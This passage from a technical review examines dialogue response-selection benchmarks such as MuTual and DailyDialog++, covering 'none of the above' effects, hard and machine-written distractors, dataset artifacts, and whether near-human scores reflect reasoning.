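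They used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, an unpublished set of Spanish university entrance questions. They tested 16 models, all from early 2025 or before, in English and Spanish. These are some of the results on MMLU in English:

| Model | Original questions | "None of the other answers" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
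| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of memorization, since its public questions were probably in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. As further evidence, they write that models lose more on questions in the original language than on translations, but their own figures show a slightly larger average loss on the translations of both sets (58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% for UNED-Access).

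GPT-3.5's 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been biased against the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because exams often include "none of the others" as an option, but it is rarely correct. A model that has learned this pattern would score badly even on questions it could otherwise answer by reasoning. The test therefore measures how readily a model chooses this kind of option as well as its ability to reject the others.

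Some questions also stop making sense after the replacement. In an example from *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the correct name for a developing animal is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes defensible, because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues judged between 50% and 73% of MMLU questions suitable for the replacement, depending on the field. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95%, so some of the losses they measured may come from questions with another acceptable answer.

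Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having a clinician check 100 medical exam questions and keeping the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was clearly correct. DeepSeek-R1's score still fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. The paper's text and table give conflicting figures for the other three models. Unsuitable questions therefore can't explain the whole drop, but a clinician's check doesn't remove a model's bias against the option.

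### Reluctance or inability?

Measuring that bias requires both questions where "None of the above" is right and questions where it is wrong. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on both. The average score was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right option, and 67.4% when it replaced a random wrong one. MuTual-plus mixes these two kinds of replacement in a ratio of one to three. In that ratio, Tam and colleagues' averages would combine to 59.3%, a drop of only 14.5 points from the original score, even though the drop is 38.8 points when the right option is missing.

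But the models must sometimes have chosen "None of the above" when the right answer was available. If they had always avoided that option, removing a wrong answer should have raised their scores above 73.8%.

Training on such questions changed how often a model chose "None of the above" more than how well it judged when that option was right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with examples of good and bad answers. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. The average of the two scores rose by about ten points. But if the option were right in one question out of four, as in MuTual-plus, the overall score would barely change, from 55.2% to 55.4%.

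The wording of the substitute option also affects scores, even though the reasoning needed to reject the other options is the same. When the right option was replaced, Llama 3 8B scored 32.3% with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found a similar effect for GPT-3.5 on five-option mathematics questions where none of the specific answers was right. The model scored 16.7% when the last option was "Something else" and 32.3% when it was "None of the above".

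People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer. But the three specialists who took MuTual-plus lost less than a point, perhaps because it is easier to reject an illogical reply than a wrong fact.

Unfamiliarity with the format is probably not the whole explanation. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) used prompts with worked examples in which "None of the above" was correct. Most models, except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, still scored no more than 48.5% on such questions. The paper's explanation is that a model may look for the best available option without checking whether it is right. That strategy works on MuTual, where one reply is always correct, but fails on the quarter of MuTual-plus items where the right reply is missing.

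Willingness and ability can be measured separately. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports two rates. Its hit rate is how often a model chooses "None of the above" when that is correct, and its false-choice rate is how often the model chooses it when it is wrong. The study combines them as

balanced accuracy = ½ × [hit rate + (1 − false-choice rate)]

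Always choosing the option and never choosing it both score 50%. The open models had an average hit rate of 25.7% and a false-choice rate of 5.2%, which gives a score of 60.3%. They rarely chose the option, but did so more often when it was right. Shuffling the options barely changed either rate, so the option's position was not the main reason they rarely chose it. The same two rates for MuTual-plus would show directly whether RoBERTa-MC chose the safe response too often.

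### Newer models

Low scores on the replaced questions could also mean that a model never knew the original answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dealt with this by counting only mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run. They then removed the right option and told the model that it could abstain. The model lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining.

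GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. These rates are much lower than the losses in the 2025 studies, but the task is easier in mathematics because a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is among the options. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison because the two sets also differ in size and number of options.

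Instructions to abstain made a large difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt only described the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect. The main weakness of this design is that a model that always abstained would get a perfect abstention score, whereas it would score only about 25% on MuTual-plus.

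Some models answer confidently even when every listed choice is wrong. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three models that return a probability for each choice, with the probabilities adding up to 1. On questions with no correct choice, two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time and gave their top choice an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87. RoBERTa-MC's probabilities for the four candidates also add up to 1, so a high probability for one reply shows only that the model scored it above the other three.

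## Does training on harder distractors cure the reliance on similarity?

Training on harder distractors makes models much better at rejecting distractors of the same kind, but it has not made them reliable at judging whether a reply fits the conversation. On one test with hand-written adversarial distractors, BERT's accuracy rises from 77.8% to 91.2% after training on other distractors written by the same annotators. Some of this gain carries over to distractors from other sources. The rest may come from the annotators' writing habits, which a model can learn without following the conversation.

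### DailyDialog++

Harder distractors were scarce until Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) released DailyDialog++ in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. The dataset has 19,071 contexts taken from everyday English conversations. Each context has five correct replies written by annotators and five random distractors taken from other contexts. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial distractors.

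An annotator wrote each adversarial distractor using words from the context or words related to them, which could be synonyms, antonyms, homonyms or words that often appear alongside the originals, as "injuries" does with "acrobatics". Two more annotators then removed or rewrote any distractor that was not clearly wrong, and another person made a final check.

In one DailyDialog++ context, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake" and claims to do 30 a minute, which the other speaker doubts. One correct reply is "Start your timer, here we go." The distractors include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and an offer of a piece of cake before the gym. A person can immediately reject both because they change the subject. MuTual's distractors more often stay on the subject but get something wrong, so rejecting them takes closer reading. DailyDialog++ mainly tests whether shared words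 mislead a model.

Sai and colleagues had models accept or reject each reply separately. Half the replies in each test are right, so guessing scores 50%. Their own model, DEB, is BERT trained further on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges. BERT+DNN is a small network that takes fixed BERT vectors as input, and RUBER-Large is a recurrent network.

| Model | Distractors in fine-tuning | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, adversarial test |
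|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT+DNN | Adversarial | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| BERT+DNN | Both | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Training on Reddit did little to protect DEB from adversarial distractors. When trained with only random distractors, DEB accepted 88% of correct replies when they were intact, 69% after Sai and colleagues jumbled the words, and 60% after they removed everything but the nouns. It seems to have judged replies largely by their vocabulary.

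In the rows for adversarial training alone, BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large became good at rejecting replies that reuse the context's words but bad at rejecting unrelated replies. A model that had learned to follow a conversation should find unrelated replies easier to reject. DEB avoided this problem, probably because its Reddit training had already included an equal number of random distractors.

### Writing distractors by machine

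Hand-written distractors are expensive, so Gupta and colleagues looked for ways to generate them. They first sorted chatbots' mistakes and the distractors in DailyDialog++ into seven categories.

| Error | Context | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | Someone is happy that the other speaker is okay | "My friend is always happy." |
| Wrong time | A question about plans for Monday | An account of yesterday's anniversary party |
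| Contradictory or stray detail | "Did you enjoy your stay?" | "I enjoyed the concert a lot." |
| Wrong speaker | A job applicant must name a starting salary | An offer to pay extra for overtime |
| No direct answer | A waiter asks about the main course | The speaker knows how to make noodles |
| Wrong strategy, such as emotion or style | "I can't find the paper clips." | "Ok, great work." |
| Poor language | A customer asks for mixed drinks | A garbled sentence about dividing an order |

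Their first method, mask-and-fill, damages a line that already suits the context:

1. Take a right reply, an earlier turn or a line that a search engine finds for the context.
2. Blank out at least two randomly chosen parts of it.
3. Have a version of GPT-2 fill the blanks while it reads a different, randomly chosen conversation.
4. Discard results that are too close to the original, and keep the most fluent of the rest.

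This GPT-2 was trained to fill blanks so that a reply suits its conversation. When given the wrong conversation, it inserts things that don't belong. In one filled-in reply, a guest asked about their hotel stay says they enjoyed "the marriage". To avoid restoring an acceptable reply by accident, Gupta and colleagues barred the model from reusing the words they had removed and made closely related words 100 times less probable.

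The second method, keyword-guided generation, uses GPT-2 to write a new line. GPT-2 first learns to write replies from a conversation and a few keywords. It then receives one to three keywords from the real context, together with an unrelated conversation. For example, given the keyword "license" from the context "How long did it take you to get your license?" and an unrelated conversation about visiting a park, GPT-2 writes "We will bring our license and documents." A variant called Key-sem often replaces a keyword with a related word, so the distractor may share the context's topic without repeating its words.

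*Pneg* replaces these specialized models with a GPT-3 prompt. The prompt contains two DailyDialog++ contexts with their hand-written distractors, then a new context and an instruction to create five irrelevant replies that use the new context's keywords. In one context, an interviewer tells a rejected applicant that the reason "is hard to tell", and GPT-3 reuses the phrase in a remark about how hard it is to tell two companies' products apart. This method cost about three cents per context, roughly a tenth of what annotators cost. When the prompt asked for "negative" instead of "irrelevant" replies, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative ones.

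### How much the harder distractors help

The next table shows BERT's results on DailyDialog++ after training on random distractors plus five more per context from the source listed. The accuracy figures come from Gupta and colleagues, who had BERT accept or reject each reply. The R6@1 figures come from *Pneg*, where BERT chose between one right reply and five distractors. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy and an R6@1 of 17%. BM25 is a search method that weights shared words much as TF-IDF does.

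| Source of extra distractors | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, random | R6@1, adversarial | R6@1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8% | 89.3% | 67.4% | 86.5% |
| Lines similar to the right reply | 79.1% | 89.3% | 67.2% | 88.1% |
| Lines that BM25 finds for the context | 84.4% | 87.7% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Keyword-guided (Key-sem) | 87.0% | 89.3% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
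| GPT-3 | – | – | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Annotators | 91.2% | 88.0% | 95.4% | 87.0% |

All the adversarial tests use distractors written by the annotators. Training on mask-and-fill distractors gives about 72% of the accuracy gain from hand-written ones, and training on GPT-3 distractors gives about 94% of the gain in R6@1.

Gupta and colleagues also report R@1 and MRR, but their figures for BERT and ELECTRA can't be right. BERT with random distractors has an R@1 of 0.906 and an MRR of 0.742 on the adversarial test, yet MRR cannot be lower than R@1. The two columns look swapped, but swapping them back doesn't fix every row. In this row, R@1 would become 0.742, and the MRR could then be at most (1 + 0.742)/2 = 0.871, not 0.906, even if the right reply ranked second on all the remaining items. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

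The losses on the random test are small and inconsistent. When BERT is trained on hand-written distractors, its accuracy falls by 1.3 points but its R6@1 rises by half a point. ELECTRA's R6@1 falls by two points when it is trained on GPT-3's distractors. Gupta and colleagues attribute the losses to the random test itself, where models score better by relying on similarity.

### Changing the training instead of the distractors

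Whang and colleagues kept the random distractors and added three tasks about the order of a conversation. Each task starts from five consecutive turns of a training dialogue. In insertion, the model gets four of them and must find where the fifth belongs. In deletion, it must find a turn added from another dialogue. In search, the first four turns are shuffled, and the model must find the one that came just before the fifth. The tasks need no human labels, and the model learns them together with response selection.

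With the extra training tasks, the average R10@1 of the four models rose from 0.259 to 0.377 on the test in which a line copied from the context replaces one distractor, and from 0.842 to 0.862 on the ordinary test. Scores on the copied-line test tended to improve during training, whereas they had fallen without the extra tasks. But even the best model, ELECTRA+, failed on 56% of the copied-line items.

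It is unclear which task helped, because Whang and colleagues tested the tasks separately only on the ordinary test. Deletion contributed most there, but it is also the task most like ordinary training, since it uses a turn from another dialogue, which usually has a different topic. Insertion and search use turns from one dialogue, so a model gets little help from topic. These two tasks seem more likely to teach it that a related line can be in the wrong place. Separate scores on the copied-line test would show which task helped.

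Han and colleagues tried to make BERT rely less on shared words by first training a very simple model that uses nothing else. Its input is four Jaccard similarities. Two compare the reply with the whole context and two with the last turn, in each case once by word fragments and once by morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of Korean words. They then fixed this model and combined its output with BERT's during training. If p_b(y) is the probability that the simple model gives to label y ("right" or "wrong"), and p_d(y) is BERT's, the combined probability is

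p_a(y) = p_b(y) p_d(y) / Σₗ p_b(l) p_d(l)

and the loss for an example with the correct label y is

−log p_a(y) = −log p_b(y) − log p_d(y) + log Σₗ p_b(l) p_d(l)

Suppose BERT gives each of two correct replies a probability of 0.5. The first shares many words with its context, and the simple model gives it 0.9. The second shares few and gets 0.2. Because BERT favors neither outcome, the combined probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.2, so the losses are 0.11 and 1.61 with natural logarithms. In ordinary training both would be 0.69. The gradient that raises BERT's score for a correct reply is proportional to 1 − p_a, where p_a is the combined probability, so it is eight times as large for the second reply. BERT therefore learns mostly from examples where word overlap does not identify the correct reply. After training, BERT is used without the simple model.

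The table gives Korean BERT's results. The search-result test uses lines that resemble the context, and the error test uses human-written pairs of right and wrong replies.

| Training | Ordinary test | Search results | All written errors | Repetition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 36.2% | 39.4% | 12.9% |
| With debiasing | 85.4% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 26.2% |
| With the three tasks | 87.5% | 38.8% | 42.9% | 26.2% |
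| With both | 87.0% | 40.4% | 47.2% | 40.0% |
| Guessing | 10% | about 44% | 50% | 50% |

The two methods work well together, but BERT still scores below chance on both of the harder tests. About 63% of the 7.8-point gain on written errors comes from repetition, which makes up only 18% of the cases. The score on negation improves by 2.4 points, and the score on replies that ask for information already given doesn't improve.

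This pattern fits what the debiasing method can do. The method makes certain training examples count more in BERT's training, but it cannot add missing ones, and wrong replies that share many words with the context are rare among random distractors. The simple model also measures only shared words, so it may miss a reply that matches the context only in topic.

### General understanding or one source's style?

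A model that scores higher on adversarial distractors may have learned to check whether a reply makes sense. It may instead have learned to count shared words against a reply, or to recognize the distractor writers' style.

DailyDialog++ has at least one cue of the last kind. Its adversarial distractors average 13.8 words and its right replies 10.1, so a model could often be correct by rejecting long replies. The subject matter may be another cue. For the failed job interview, the annotators' distractors include a remark about an interview at "Titan company" and one about a woman who marched into an office, while many right replies are reactions such as "Well what can I say!"

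Models learn quickly from these distractors. When Sai and colleagues added 500 of them to DEB's training data, about 1% of the total, the share of adversarial distractors that DEB rejected rose from 45.6% to 70.9%. DEB may have learned an easy cue, or it may already have been able to detect incoherent replies and needed only a few examples to start using that ability.

The lines that BM25 finds are better evidence, because people said them in other conversations and nobody wrote them as distractors. Training on them gives about half the accuracy gain of training on hand-written distractors. This part of the gain cannot come from recognizing the annotators' style. It could still come from learning to reject responses with high word overlap, since BM25 selects lines for that overlap.

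Results on PersonaChat support the same conclusion. *Pneg* reports that BERT trained with random distractors had an R@1 of 31.6% on a test with a copied line. Training with GPT-3's distractors raised this to 68.4%, although GPT-3 had seen examples only from DailyDialog++ and a copied line has none of GPT-3's style. Training with BM25's distractors raised it to 63.7%. But on the random test, the score fell from 81.5% to 77.4% with GPT-3's distractors and to 71.8% with BM25's. A model that had begun to treat similarity to the context as a sign of a wrong reply would show both effects, because right replies also tend to resemble the context.

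GPT-3's advantage on DailyDialog++ may be partly stylistic, since its prompt contains distractors by the same annotators who wrote the test. BERT trained on GPT-3's distractors scored 92.8% on the adversarial test when the prompt had two examples and 84.1% when it had none. *Pneg* attributes the lower score to GPT-3 writing more acceptable replies when it has no examples. The random-test score also fell, from 85.9% to 79.9%, which supports *Pneg*'s explanation, because losing the annotators' style should hurt only on the adversarial test. Drawing the examples from a pool of nine contexts worked nearly as well as drawing them from the full 9,259.

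Agreement with human judgment is a more independent test. Gupta and colleagues compared models' scores with people's ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from chatbots. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.313 for BERT trained with random distractors, 0.371 with hand-written distractors and 0.401 with Key-sem. A method that changes names, numbers or negatives in the right reply reached 0.388, though it gave no improvement on the adversarial test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real chatbots make more factual mistakes and contradictions than that test contains. Hand-written distractors were the best training for a test written by the same annotators, but not for judging chatbots' replies.

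All these correlations are modest, and none of the methods removed the trained models' shared tendency to give a reply a low score because it doesn't address the question directly. For example, if someone responds to "Will you join us for the concert?" by saying that it is supposed to rain this week, most people would understand the reply as a likely no, but the models tend to score it low.

The clearest demonstration of a style shortcut comes from document search. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search models to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, some of them existing documents found by BM25 and others generated by a language model. When the researchers clustered all the texts by their vectors, about 24% of the generated documents formed groups of their own. The search model soon learned to reject the generated documents, and their weight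 in the training calculation fell more than a thousandfold, while the existing documents remained difficult.

The written documents still harmed training, however. They continued to change the model's parameters substantially, but in directions less and less related to relevance. Mixing them into the training data lowered the ranking score on NQ, a set of search questions, from 77.2 to 74.3 out of 100. Dialogue models have generally gained from generated distractors, so this result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a model can learn to recognize the source of a distractor even when the text is fluent and relevant.

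This concern also applies to MuTual, although none of these studies used it. The same annotators wrote the distractors in its training and test sets, so a fine-tuned model could learn their habits from the training set and exploit them on the test set.

### Distractors that are acceptable replies

A false distractor is a reply that the dataset marks as wrong but a person would accept. Random selection produces some of these. When Sai and colleagues had people check 500 random distractors, the checkers confirmed only 95% as irrelevant.

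That 5% matters more than it seems to, because each item has several distractors. Suppose each of n distractors has a probability q of being acceptable, and a perfect judge guesses among all the acceptable replies. The judge's expected R@1 is

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹] / [(n + 1)q]

With five distractors and q = 0.05, this is 88%. Distractors designed to be close to the context could be worse, so *Pneg* had three people classify 500 from each of three sources.

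| Source | No harder than random | Adversarial | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-fill | 56.6% | 41.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.6% | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Annotators | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-3's distractors included three times as many acceptable replies as the annotators' did. In *Pneg*'s example, one speaker says that a company has called about an interview, the other advises preparing for it, and the first asks, "How?" One of GPT-3's distractors is "To be honest man, I don't know what to say," which a friend could easily answer.

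False distractors may also explain why BERT, after training on hand-written distractors, scores 95.4% on the adversarial test but only 87.0% on the random one, which should be easier. These scores are close to what the formula gives, which is 97% for the adversarial test, using the annotators' rate of 1.4%, and 88% for the random one. The calculation is rough, because different people made the two checks, and one version of ELECTRA reached 90.8% on the random test, above the formula's 88%. Exposure to the annotators' style in training could also have raised BERT's adversarial score.

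Training on false distractors, meaning replies that actually fit the conversation, can be worse than training without extra distractors. In *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a Chinese dialogue model to write distractors for the Taobao shopping corpus. Because a good dialogue model tends to write good replies, they first garbled the conversation. They either swapped the last turn with an earlier one, or replaced the last few turns with lines from elsewhere and made the reply include a keyword from the original. They then kept the reply that the model scored as least likely to follow the real conversation.

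| Distractors in BERT's training | R10@1 |
|---|---|
| Original random distractors | 61.0% |
| With more random distractors | 61.4% |
| With generated distractors | 66.1% |
| The same, without the final selection | 62.2% |
| The same, without garbling | 43.1% |

Without garbling, BERT scored 18 points lower than with ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to natural replies that the dialogue model wrote and the training data marked as wrong. The 5.1-point gain from the full method may be overstated, since Whang and colleagues got 64.1% from ordinary BERT on the same corpus. Still, Taobao's test distractors come from a search system, so the gain is unlikely to come from recognizing generated text.

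Searching for difficult distractors has a similar risk, because the lines that best match a context include some good replies to it. A better search system increases this risk unless someone checks the results. In *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, Penha and Hauff (2022) trained models to find a reply in an entire collection rather than a short list. Their models did worse when the training distractors were harder. They found evidence that mislabeled replies contributed strongly to this, and that denoising, a way of reducing such errors, made the harder distractors useful.

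### Large language models and DailyDialog++

Prompted language models reject most of these adversarial distractors without special training. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on the right replies and adversarial distractors in DailyDialog++, and compared them with a small model they had trained on the same dataset.

| Model | Right replies accepted | Adversarial distractors rejected | Overall |
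|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

GPT-4 mostly makes the opposite errors to BERT. It rejects almost a fifth of the right replies and hardly ever accepts a distractor that reuses the context's words. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of replies that can suit one conversation. Strictness may also contribute, since a model that rejected every reply would score 100% on the distractors. GPT-3.5's results partly fit this pattern. In response selection, a model only needs to rank the right reply above the others, so GPT-4 might do better there than its 80.4% suggests.

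The small model leads by only two points overall, and it was trained on replies by the annotators who wrote the test. Some of that lead could therefore come from learning what those annotators considered a good reply. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often people who had not worked on the dataset would accept the same replies.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write correct replies and adversarial distractors for PersonaChat and another dialogue dataset, TopicalChat, using instructions much like those for DailyDialog++. People checked 1,200 of these and judged more than 98% appropriate for their purpose. To avoid favoring GPT-4's own writing, the researchers used other language models to rate the replies in these two datasets.

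## What do near-human scores on MuTual show about reasoning?

Trained models came within a few points of the human score on MuTual in 2020, the year the dataset appeared. This shows that a model can learn to answer MuTual's items, but it is much weaker evidence of an ability to reason about conversations in general. The best scores come from models trained on replies by the same annotators who wrote the test, so a high score could reflect reasoning, familiarity with those annotators' habits, or both.

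### Scores since 2020

The best model in the original paper got 71.3% of the test items right. Later that year, *A Graph Reasoning Network for Multi-turn Response Selection via Customized Pre-training* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reported 91.5% for its network, GRN.

| Model | Year | Part of the data | MuTual | MuTual-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original paper | 2020 | Test | 71.3% | 62.6% |
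| GRN | 2020 | Test | 91.5% | 84.1% |
| GRN | 2020 | Development | 93.5% | – |
| MDFN | 2020 | Probably development | 92.3% | – |
| IRRGN | 2022 | Development | 93.1% | – |
| BiDeN | 2022 | Probably development | 93.5% | – |
| ChatGPT, not trained on MuTual | 2023 | Probably development | 76.2% | – |
| People | 2020 | Test | 93.8% | 93.0% |

The scores for MDFN, BiDeN and ChatGPT come from *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the whole comparison probably uses MuTual's development set rather than its test set. The paper gives the number of test items as 886, but the development set has 886 items too. Its TF-IDF score of 27.6% matches the development score in the original MuTual paper, where the test score is 27.9%, and its other baselines also differ from the test scores.

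BiDeN's 93.5% is probably not as close to the human score as it looks. GRN also scored 93.5% on the development set, but its test score of 91.5% was 2.3 points below the human score. Liu and colleagues kept the version of GRN that did best on the development set, which tends to inflate that score. The apparent rise from GRN's 91.5% to MDFN's 92.3% and BiDeN's 93.5% also disappears when GRN's development score is used, so the scores show no clear progress on MuTual after 2020.

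GRN's mistakes also differ from people's, although their R@1 scores are nearly the same, so different things are apparently difficult for each. When GRN did not rank the right reply first, it ranked it second about 80% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Its R@2 of 98.3% is higher than the human 97.1%.

### What the specialized models add

Much of the improvement came from better encoders and training rather than components designed for dialogue. ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, scored 84.7% in Liu and colleagues' tests. RoBERTa scored 71.3% in the original MuTual paper and 82.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests, and *PathReasoner* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 87.5% for its large version. Model size and training settings probably explain RoBERTa's 16-point range, which is wider than GRN's 6.8-point lead over ALBERT.

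GRN makes three additions to ALBERT:

- **Extra pretraining.** The model reads MuTual's training dialogues without the candidates. It learns to tell ordered dialogues from shuffled ones, and to tell whether a group of turns came before or after a given turn.
- **A graph.** Each turn and the candidate form the points of a network. Links join neighboring turns and turns with related keywords, and the model passes information along the links.
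- **A comparison of candidates.** Another part looks at the results for all four replies together.

On the development set, GRN's score fell by 3.0 points without the pretraining, 2.0 without the graph and 2.2 without the comparison part. Each drop equals 18 to 27 items.

GRN's lead over ALBERT was larger on short dialogues than on the longest ones, even though Liu and colleagues designed its graph to combine clues from different turns. The lead was 6.5 points on dialogues with two turns, 11.0 on those with three and 5.9 on those with six or more. With one-way links in the graph, GRN scored as low as 88.6%, below the 91.5% it got with no graph. The best graph let information flow both ways. This fits the earlier finding that RoBERTa-MC lost little when the turns were shuffled, although pretraining on turn order did help GRN.

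Other models add information about the speakers. MDFN, the network from *Filling the Gap*, processes words from the same turn, other turns and each speaker separately before combining the results. In *STRUDEL*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to represent seven facts about a dialogue, including how the speakers are related, what each wants and what they agree on. Annotators wrote these facts for 400 dialogues from MuTual and DREAM, and could state the speakers' relationship in 54.5% of those from MuTual.

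One of GRN's published errors resembles the mistakes of much simpler models. A speaker rejects an earlier conclusion and gives the number 3023, but GRN selects a reply with 1323. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the complex logic and to what the speaker leaves unsaid.

### Gains that do not carry over

Models built for logical reasoning gain much less on MuTual than on the logic questions of ReClor. Xu and colleagues compared two such models, PathReasoner and Logiformer, with RoBERTa-Large. PathReasoner rewrites each sentence as a logical form, such as OnlyIf(A, B), and trains on logically equivalent versions of the text. Logiformer builds graphs of a text's logic and grammar.

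| Model | MuTual | MuTual-plus | DREAM, test | ReClor, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.46% | 80.47% | 84.74% | 55.60% |
| Logiformer | 88.04% | 79.68% | 83.76% | 63.50% |
| PathReasoner | 88.93% | 81.49% | 86.84% | 64.10% |

If the MuTual scores come from 886 items, Logiformer answered five more items correctly than RoBERTa-Large on MuTual and seven fewer on MuTual-plus. PathReasoner answered 13 more correctly on MuTual and nine more on MuTual-plus. The standard error of a single score is more than a point, or about ten items, so none of these differences is reliable. On ReClor, though, both models score about eight points higher than RoBERTa-Large.

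Xu and colleagues also added, deleted or changed logical connectives in some passages, which broke the original meaning. RoBERTa-Large responded to the change in 22% of cases and PathReasoner in 72%, yet PathReasoner scored only 1.5 points higher on MuTual. Everyday dialogues may seldom depend on words like "unless", or RoBERTa may find the answer in other ways. In either case, a high MuTual score is weak evidence of sensitivity to logical connectives.

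ReClor also shows how a model can match people's total score without matching their reasoning. PathReasoner's 64.1% is slightly above the graduate students' 63.0%, and Xu and colleagues say it surpasses human performance. On the EASY items, which other models could answer from the options alone, PathReasoner scored 80.9% and the students 57.1%. On the HARD items, PathReasoner scored 50.9% and the students 67.2%. The comparison is rough because there were only ten students, but PathReasoner's lead comes entirely from questions that may not require the passage. Splitting MuTual in the same way would show whether GRN, which scored 91.5%, also does better than people on the easy items and worse on the hard ones.

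On MuTual-plus, GRN remains 8.9 points behind people. The formula from the section on MuTual-plus suggests that GRN would score about 70% if it never chose the safe response and 95% if it always judged correctly when to choose it. Its actual score of 84.1% is a little over halfway between the two. The equivalent share is about a fifth for the original RoBERTa and 87% for people. Most of GRN's remaining gap therefore seems to come from errors in deciding when none of the ordinary replies is good enough, which Liu and colleagues also name as an unsolved problem.

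### Why did trained models beat ChatGPT?

In June 2023, Qin and colleagues tested ChatGPT and an earlier GPT-3.5 model on MuTual, with an instruction but no worked examples. ChatGPT scored 76.2% and the earlier model 75.2%. They conclude that ChatGPT is better at dialogue, but a difference of nine items is too small to establish this. The 17-point gap between ChatGPT and BiDeN is much larger than chance would produce.

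Qin and colleagues found even larger gaps on tasks that need little reasoning, so BiDeN's higher score may not mean it is better at this kind of reasoning. In named entity recognition, where a model labels names of people, places and organizations, ChatGPT scored 53.2 and the best trained model 94.6. Each dataset for that task has its own conventions about what counts as a name, and models learn them in training. For example, ChatGPT marked "Bowling" as a miscellaneous name, which is defensible but wrong by the dataset's rules.

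MuTual's annotators had habits too, and the candidate-only scores give a rough idea of how much these could help. RoBERTa-MC's 47.7% without the dialogue is what a model would score if it could identify the answer to 30% of the items and guessed on the rest. Suppose ChatGPT used none of these cues, and that its errors were spread evenly over items with and without them. Adding the cues would raise its score to

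76.2 + 0.30 × 23.8 = 83.3%

This would close about seven points of the 17-point gap. To close all of it, the cues would have to reveal the answer to 73% of the items, and a model trained on the candidates alone would then score about 80%. If BiDeN scored near 80% after such training, habits could explain its whole lead, but a score near 50% would leave most of the lead unexplained.

The prompt may also have lowered ChatGPT's score. When Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to think step by step, its score rose from 23.8% to 78.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell from 61.1% to 55.5% on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts. They report no such comparison for MuTual, where the instruction could have raised or lowered the score. On other tasks, ChatGPT also sometimes did not follow the required answer format, for example by replying "It is unclear"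 to a yes-or-no question.

A few worked examples in the prompt would help separate these explanations, since they can show a model the format without teaching it many of the annotators' habits. New items by different writers would help even more. BiDeN's lead should mostly remain on those items if it came from reasoning, and shrink if it came from the original annotators' habits.

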